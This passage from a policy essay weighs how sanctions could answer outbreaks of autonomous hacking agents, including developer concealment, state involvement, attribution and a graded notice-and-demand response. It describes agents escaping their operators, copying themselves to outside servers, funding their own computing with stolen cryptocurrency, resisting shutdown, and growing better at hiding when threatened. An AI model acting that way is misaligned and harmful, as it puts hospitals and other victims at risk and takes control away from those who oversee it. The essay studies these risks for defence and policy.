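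A developer can have a strong financial incentive to conceal an intrusion. Suppose it believes that the victim has a 10 percent chance of discovering the intrusion without being told, and that the penalty is €50 million whether or not the developer reports it. Reporting then costs €50 million, while silence costs an average of €5 million. Leaving aside conscience and reputation, reporting becomes the better choice only if the penalty for a concealed intrusion is more than ten times the penalty for a reported one.

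Australia's proposals partly reflect this. The parliamentary committee's final report recommends barring regulators from using information in a compulsory report to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time are also expected to get some protection.

The difficulty with such protection is that investigators learn from the report where to look. Once OpenAI had named the portal and the month, Services Australia could presumably find the intrusion in its own records. The protection would do little for the company if that counted as an independent investigation, but if it didn't, a careless company could escape liability by reporting first. A reasonable compromise would reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly, but not remove it for those that were reckless, and would leave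 victims free to sue.

Governments could apply the same idea to sanctions by announcing that they won't sanction a developer that reports an intrusion within, say, 15 days, preserves its records and helps the victims, unless it meant to cause harm. OpenAI would have missed that deadline by two weeks in the Medicare case. The promise would have to bind several governments to be worth much, since the EU could otherwise sanction a company that had reported an intrusion to Australia.

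### Sanctions for concealment or refusal to stop

A narrower policy would reserve sanctions for developers that hide an outbreak or refuse to end it. A very heavy penalty is useful in these cases because it has to deter developers that have a good chance of never being caught. The narrower policy also avoids most of the objection about hostile purpose, since a company that lies about its agents breaking into hospitals has chosen to lie, even though it may not have wanted the break-ins.

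Concealment may not fit the existing laws, however, and is hard to prove. To list a party, the EU has to connect it to a cyber-attack. A developer that keeps quiet while its agents are inside hospital systems is arguably facilitating the attack by omission, but one that hides an intrusion after it ends did not help it happen, so the Council might need to add a criterion to cover that case. To prove concealment, governments would also need a source inside the company. The committee's proposed evaluators, who would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, could be that source, and so could employees if the law protected those who report incidents.

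The case for sanctions is much clearer if the developer refuses to stop its agents. Suppose that on the third day of the invented outbreak, Germany, France and Spain send the developer their evidence and demand that it shut the agents down within 24 hours. If it can do so but refuses, the governments don't have to infer what it knew. Complying later would be a reason to take the company off the sanctions list, and sanctions over hacking have rarely given their targets such a clear way to get off it. A company that tries to stop its agents and fails is in a different position, and freezing its money could make it harder to stop them.

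OpenAI meets neither condition on the public evidence. The known intrusion had ended before the company found it, and the company disclosed it, although slowly and with an error about the credentials. A regulator with a reporting deadline could have fined OpenAI for the 29-day delay.

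## Could sanctions reach states and suppliers behind an AI agent outbreak?

A developer may be willing but unable to stop its agents. The agents may have copied themselves to servers it doesn't control, or a government's hacking unit may have been running them from the start. Foreign officials or the managers of a hosting company may then be the only people able to end the outbreak.

Much of this is still speculation. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", a term some researchers use for systems that could run whole hacking campaigns at the level of a sophisticated criminal group. Their operators could lose control if the agents strayed from their task, an adversary took them over, or many agents interacted in unexpected ways. The article treats the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and others in 2026 as evidence that some of this already happens.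 But no public case appears to show agents paying for their own servers and surviving a serious attempt to shut them down, and the first ones to try might run out of money.

### Four ways a state could be involved

Suppose agents break into 70 European hospitals in four days, and investigators trace much of the traffic to servers in one foreign country. Its government may have released the agents on purpose, lost control of them, knowingly sheltered them, or been unable to stop them. The table shows how sanctions might apply.

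| The state's role | Who could be listed | Evidence needed | What would lift the sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released the agents on purpose | The responsible unit, its commanders and its suppliers | Orders, payments or server records that connect the unit to the agents and their task | The attacks stop, and victims receive what they need to remove the agents |
| Lost control of its own agents | The unit, if it hid the escape or refused to help | Proof that the agents were the unit's and that officials knew they had escaped | Officials warn the victims and help shut the agents down |
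| Knowingly let agents run on its territory | The hosting company and the officials protecting it | Dated warnings, and proof that the servers kept running afterwards | The servers go offline, and the host preserves their records |
| Had no means to stop them | No state body, only private suppliers that refuse to act | Proof that a supplier could have cut the agents off and refused | The supplier cuts them off |

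Governments would need little new law to sanction a state that released agents deliberately. The EU has already sanctioned a Russian military unit for NotPetya, and a unit that uses agents instead of a worm is just as responsible. In the summer of 2026, Taiwan reported an AI-assisted attack and said it suspected China-linked hackers. According to the Israeli company Dream, agents handled everything from reconnaissance to stealing data, then moved on to the government's technology suppliers. If governments imposed sanctions over such an attack, they should demand that the attacks stop rather than that the state admit to them, because a state can quietly stop while still denying everything.

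If a state lost control of its agents, the argument for sanctions would depend partly on what the agents were doing when they escaped. If one of the state's units had sent them against one country and they spread to others, the case would fit the NotPetya precedent. Agents that escaped during a test would be more like OpenAI's agents, because nobody had ordered an attack.

Officials would have a much weaker excuse for then keeping quiet while hospitals failed, but they would have strong reasons to do so. A warning would reveal a secret programme and its methods. The unit might have a hidden off switch but be unwilling to share it because it also worked on agents the unit was still using elsewhere. Governments could promise developers leniency for prompt reports, but the same promise to officials wouldn't make up for the lost secrets.

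The case for sanctioning a state that shelters someone else's agents depends mainly on what the state knew. Other governments can settle this by sending its officials the addresses of the servers, keeping proof of delivery and checking ten days later whether the servers are still running. A government might shelter agents in return for a share of stolen cryptocurrency, for example. Armed groups in Myanmar already profit from protecting scam centres, but a similar arrangement with AI agents is so far only hypothetical.

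Sanctions don't help when a state wants to stop the agents but lacks the means. Coercion is useless because its officials would already act if they could. Constraining the state would make the outbreak worse by taking money and equipment from people who need more of both. Sanctions wouldn't work as a signal of wrongdoing either, because the UN norm is against *knowingly* letting others misuse a country's territory, and this state hasn't done that. If the country has nine cybercrime investigators and no legal power to enter a data centre at night, other governments should send engineers and help its prosecutors.

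An offer of help can also help show whether a government is unable or unwilling to act. A government that refuses all help and does nothing looks more like a protector. But refusal alone proves little, because few governments would want foreign intelligence officers inside their networks. The offer should therefore include experts from a neutral country, or just a list of machines to unplug.

### Who ran the agents?

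Investigators might recover a copy of the model from a hospital's server and match it to one a company had published. That would show who made it, but not who ran it. If anyone can download it, thousands of people may be using it. One person may have retrained the model, another may have written the software that lets it use tools, and a third may have rented the servers and typed in the goal. As Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*, experts at a congressional event in October warned that responsibility is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model, or when a user directs an agent to do wrong.

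A model's origin can be a misleading clue to who is behind an attack. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hackers used Claude, an American model, but Anthropic concluded with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could examine what the hackers did because it ran the service they were using. The developer of a downloaded model has no records of how it is used. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how a Russian group's malware sent queries to an open model hosted by Hugging Face, an American company. Neither the model nor its host showed who controlled the malware.

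Scale makes this harder. More than 1.5 million agent accounts appeared within days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that only 17,000 people were behind them, an average of nearly 90 accounts each. They also warn that agents can produce false signals, by design or by making things up. An agent's notes might name an employer that doesn't exist, so they are less reliable evidence than an officer's diary.

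Better evidence comes from what people gave the agent. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, said that autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a password or access to a tool. Investigators can ask whose card paid for the server, whose password the agent used and who wrote its instructions. Even complete answers may not show that anyone wanted an attack, since the agent in the Medicare breach had a harmless research task.

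Csernatoni and Pawlak discuss proposals for cryptographic identities, which would let others verify who is behind an agent, and for logs that outsiders can audit. These would help with honest operators, and hosting companies could refuse agents that lack an identity. A military unit would be unlikely to register its own agents, but it might give them a stolen identity.

A presumption for or against state involvement would be a bad way to settle the uncertainty, though governments may be tempted to use one. A 2026 presidential memorandum adopts one for a programme that lets American companies hack foreign cybercriminals under federal supervision. As Just Security explains, officials are to assume that a criminal group has no connection to a foreign government unless intelligence clearly shows one. This would be dangerous in an outbreak. If the agents had escaped from a foreign military, an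 American company might break into that military's computers thinking they belonged to a gang. The opposite presumption, that any agent on a country's servers works for its government, would be just as bad for sanctions.

### What agents out of control would need

Agents that no longer have an operator still need computers to run on, and usually money to pay for them. Renting 50 machines at $4 an hour each would cost $4,800 a day, so $33,600 in stolen cryptocurrency would last a week. The agents also need accounts with hosting companies, and perhaps people who will pass an identity check, receive a parcel or install a machine.

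OFAC has no special rules for AI, but Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that OFAC's existing bans can cover cloud computing, access to models and technical support. If OFAC designated the agents' operator, American companies would have to stop providing it with these services. OFAC can't designate the agents themselves, because they aren't people or organisations. If nobody can identify the operator, governments can list only the suppliers. The table estimates what listing an operator or supplier could achieve, with speeds counted from the day of the listing.

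| What the agents need | What a listing could do | Likely speed | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | Cut a host off from Western customers, equipment and connections | Days to months | Hosts that can manage without Western business |
| Stolen computing power | Almost nothing | – | The owners never agreed to supply it |
| Accounts | Block listed people and companies | Hours, if the name matches | False or stolen identities |
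| Payments | Freeze money at banks and exchanges | Hours to days, once they know the wallet | Wallets that no company controls |
| Human helpers | Freeze helpers' money and deter others | Weeks or longer, because investigators must find them | Helpers who don't know whom they are working for |

If an account is attacking hospitals, a large cloud company can close it under its own terms of service after a convincing complaint, without a sanctions list. A developer can also cut off agents that reach its model over the internet, though not agents running their own copy. Sanctions help only when a supplier refuses to act, as some bulletproof hosts have.

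Sanctions add almost nothing if the agents steal their computing power. A university whose machines are running the agents is a victim, and needs someone to find and remove the agents. This is a serious gap, because agents that can break into hospitals can presumably break into universities too.

Payments look like a better target. *Enhancing the EU Response to Crypto-Enabled Sanctions Circumvention* (2026), a RUSI commentary on Russia's use of cryptocurrency republished by WiredGov, urges the EU to target the points where cryptocurrency becomes useful in the ordinary economy. Russian companies need to turn cryptocurrency into goods or cash, but AI agents might not, because some marketplaces rent out computers directly for cryptocurrency. These marketplaces are much smaller than the big cloud companies, though, and the computers' owners still need ordinary money to pay for electricity. Sanctions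 could therefore put pressure on the owners if investigators could find them.

Freezing the agents' own wallet could also raise legal problems. As in the Tornado Cash case, OFAC would have to show a foreign interest in the property, and it may not know whose money it is. If the money is stolen, it belongs to the victims, who would rather have it returned than frozen.

### An outbreak lasts days and a listing takes months

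WannaCry was over within days, but sanctions take longer. The United States took 39 days to impose them over the Sony attack, which was unusually fast, and the EU needed about a year and a half even in the Danish water case. At the Sony pace, agents that broke into ten organisations a day would have reached 390 before sanctions were imposed. AI may widen the gap between the speed of attacks and the speed of sanctions. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that, in the campaign Anthropic disclosed, Claude did months' worth of skilled work in a few days.

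A freeze takes effect at once, so the delay comes mostly from gathering evidence and agreeing on a response. Governments could prepare the legal criteria, the exceptions for hospitals and the contacts at hosting companies in advance, but not the evidence against a company they had never heard of. Sanctions are therefore a poor emergency measure, but they could help if agents survived the first response and a few hosts kept them running for months.

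### Deterring people

Deterrence requires someone who has something to lose and will change course to keep it. An agent has no income or travel plans to lose. Adding a threat of sanctions to its instructions probably wouldn't help. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that developers train agents to complete a task by any available route, without regard for the spirit of a rule. Such an agent might treat the threat as another obstacle and get better at hiding.

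Sanctions have to deter the people around the agent instead. A commander can decide not to release agents he can't switch off. An official who learns of an escape can warn the victims, and the manager of a hosting company can unplug a server. All three may have careers, savings or customers to lose. The threat is most credible against the manager, who knows exactly what he must do and can do it the same day.

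### How AI could help the targets of sanctions

Sanctions depend on banks and suppliers recognising a listed party, and AI makes that harder. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for RUSI, Arnold (2026) studies how North Korea and Iran evade sanctions to pay for weapons programmes. He distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, where people use AI for particular tasks such as forging a document, from AI-enabled evasion, where AI runs the whole scheme.

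People already use AI to evade sanctions. North Koreans who apply for remote computer jobs under false identities have used it to write their applications and disguise their faces in live video interviews. Arnold expects forged licences, bank statements and ship registrations to overwhelm checks that people still do mostly by hand.

AI could make networks of shell companies harder to detect. Investigators often uncover a network because somebody filled in a form carelessly or used the same address twice. UN investigators once discovered evasion networks through errors in the registration of a single ship, the *Koti*. AI could fill in the forms consistently and invent a different director for every company. Arnold also suggests that it could keep companies dormant until new sanctions are announced and then activate them.

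His most worrying prediction is that a network of agents could keep moving money after police had arrested the people in charge. Investigators have spent two decades learning to find the few people a network can't operate without. A smuggling ring may need months to replace a trusted organiser, but software can replace a lost agent with a copy in seconds.

These are predictions, and Arnold acknowledges that they assume AI use will keep growing. He did the research between June and November 2025, mainly through interviews and existing reports, with funding from the US State Department. The paper gives good reasons to think evasion will become cheaper, but it doesn't measure how much AI has already weakened any sanction. Arnold also expects evaders to keep needing intermediaries and secretive jurisdictions, at least in the short term, so governments would still have people and companies to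 pursue.

Among other measures, he recommends that cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do, and that financial firms verify the agents that connect to their systems. Such checks would probably do more against an outbreak than a longer sanctions list, because they apply before anyone knows the attacker's name. But they would burden honest customers, and they would be useless against stolen accounts unless companies also watched for unusual activity.

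### A graded response

Governments could reduce the problems of speed and attribution by sanctioning people for refusing to stop the agents, without first proving who released them. The response could have four steps:

1. **Notice.** Within hours, victims' governments send the hosting companies and the host country's government the server addresses, the times of the attacks and a request to preserve records. They accuse nobody.
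2. **A demand to stop.** Hosts get perhaps 24 hours to disconnect the agents, and the government gets 72 hours to act, with an offer of technical help.
3. **Listing suppliers that refuse.** A supplier goes on the list if it received the demand, could have complied and didn't. Exceptions let its innocent customers retrieve their data.
4. **Measures against state bodies.** Governments list a ministry or military unit only with evidence that it released the agents, hid their escape or protected a host that refused.

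The terms for getting off the list should be public from the second step onwards. The terms for a host could be to disconnect the agents, hand over the records and go 60 days without knowingly taking them back. EU governments must agree unanimously to remove anyone from the list, so they would have to commit beforehand to removing anyone who met the terms.

In the hospital example, suppose the agents are using 240 servers. Companies that receive a notice disconnect 190 of them within a day, and the remaining 50 belong to one host that ignores two demands. To sanction that host, governments need a case against one company rather than an unknown attacker.

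American law would probably allow this today if the host were foreign, because OFAC can designate a company for supporting an attack. The EU could try its untested clause on facilitating an attack by omission, but a criterion that explicitly covers ignoring a demand would be safer. The notices would also need to go to a more reliable address than the one OpenAI used to warn Services Australia.

### Escalation, misdirected blame and double standards

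A government that has lost control of its agents may take a public sanctions listing as an accusation that it attacked on purpose. Just Security warns that agents that escape during a government's hacking operation could set off a military confrontation. Sanctions are milder than hacking back, and governments can reverse them, but a listing in the first week could still end private talks between the two sides on switching the agents off. Governments therefore have good reason to start with a confidential notice and leave measures against state bodies until last.

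Sanctions could also hit the wrong party. A criminal group might run its agents from a rival country to get that country sanctioned. Punishing hosts only if they refuse to unplug the machines reduces this risk, because a framed host can clear itself by complying. But a host might still refuse because the evidence is secret or wrong, or miss the demand among false complaints. Governments would have to show the host enough evidence to check the claim on its own machines, even if that exposed a source.

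A dishonest host could appear to meet the demand by closing one account and opening another for the same agents, so investigators should check whether attacks from its network have stopped. If the agents move to a different company without the first host's help, that host shouldn't stay on the sanctions list because of the move.

The countries most likely to impose these sanctions are building such agents themselves. Just Security cites reports that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. According to Just Security, nothing in the presidential memorandum would keep companies from using AI agents. If an American agent escaped and reached a hospital in Brazil, the same rules would require the United States to warn the hospital and help stop the agent, or face sanctions on the agency responsible. Governments that won't accept this for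 their own agencies will have trouble persuading others that the rules are about safety. An agreement to notify one another of escapes would be easier to reach than one on sanctions, and it would get help to the hospital sooner.
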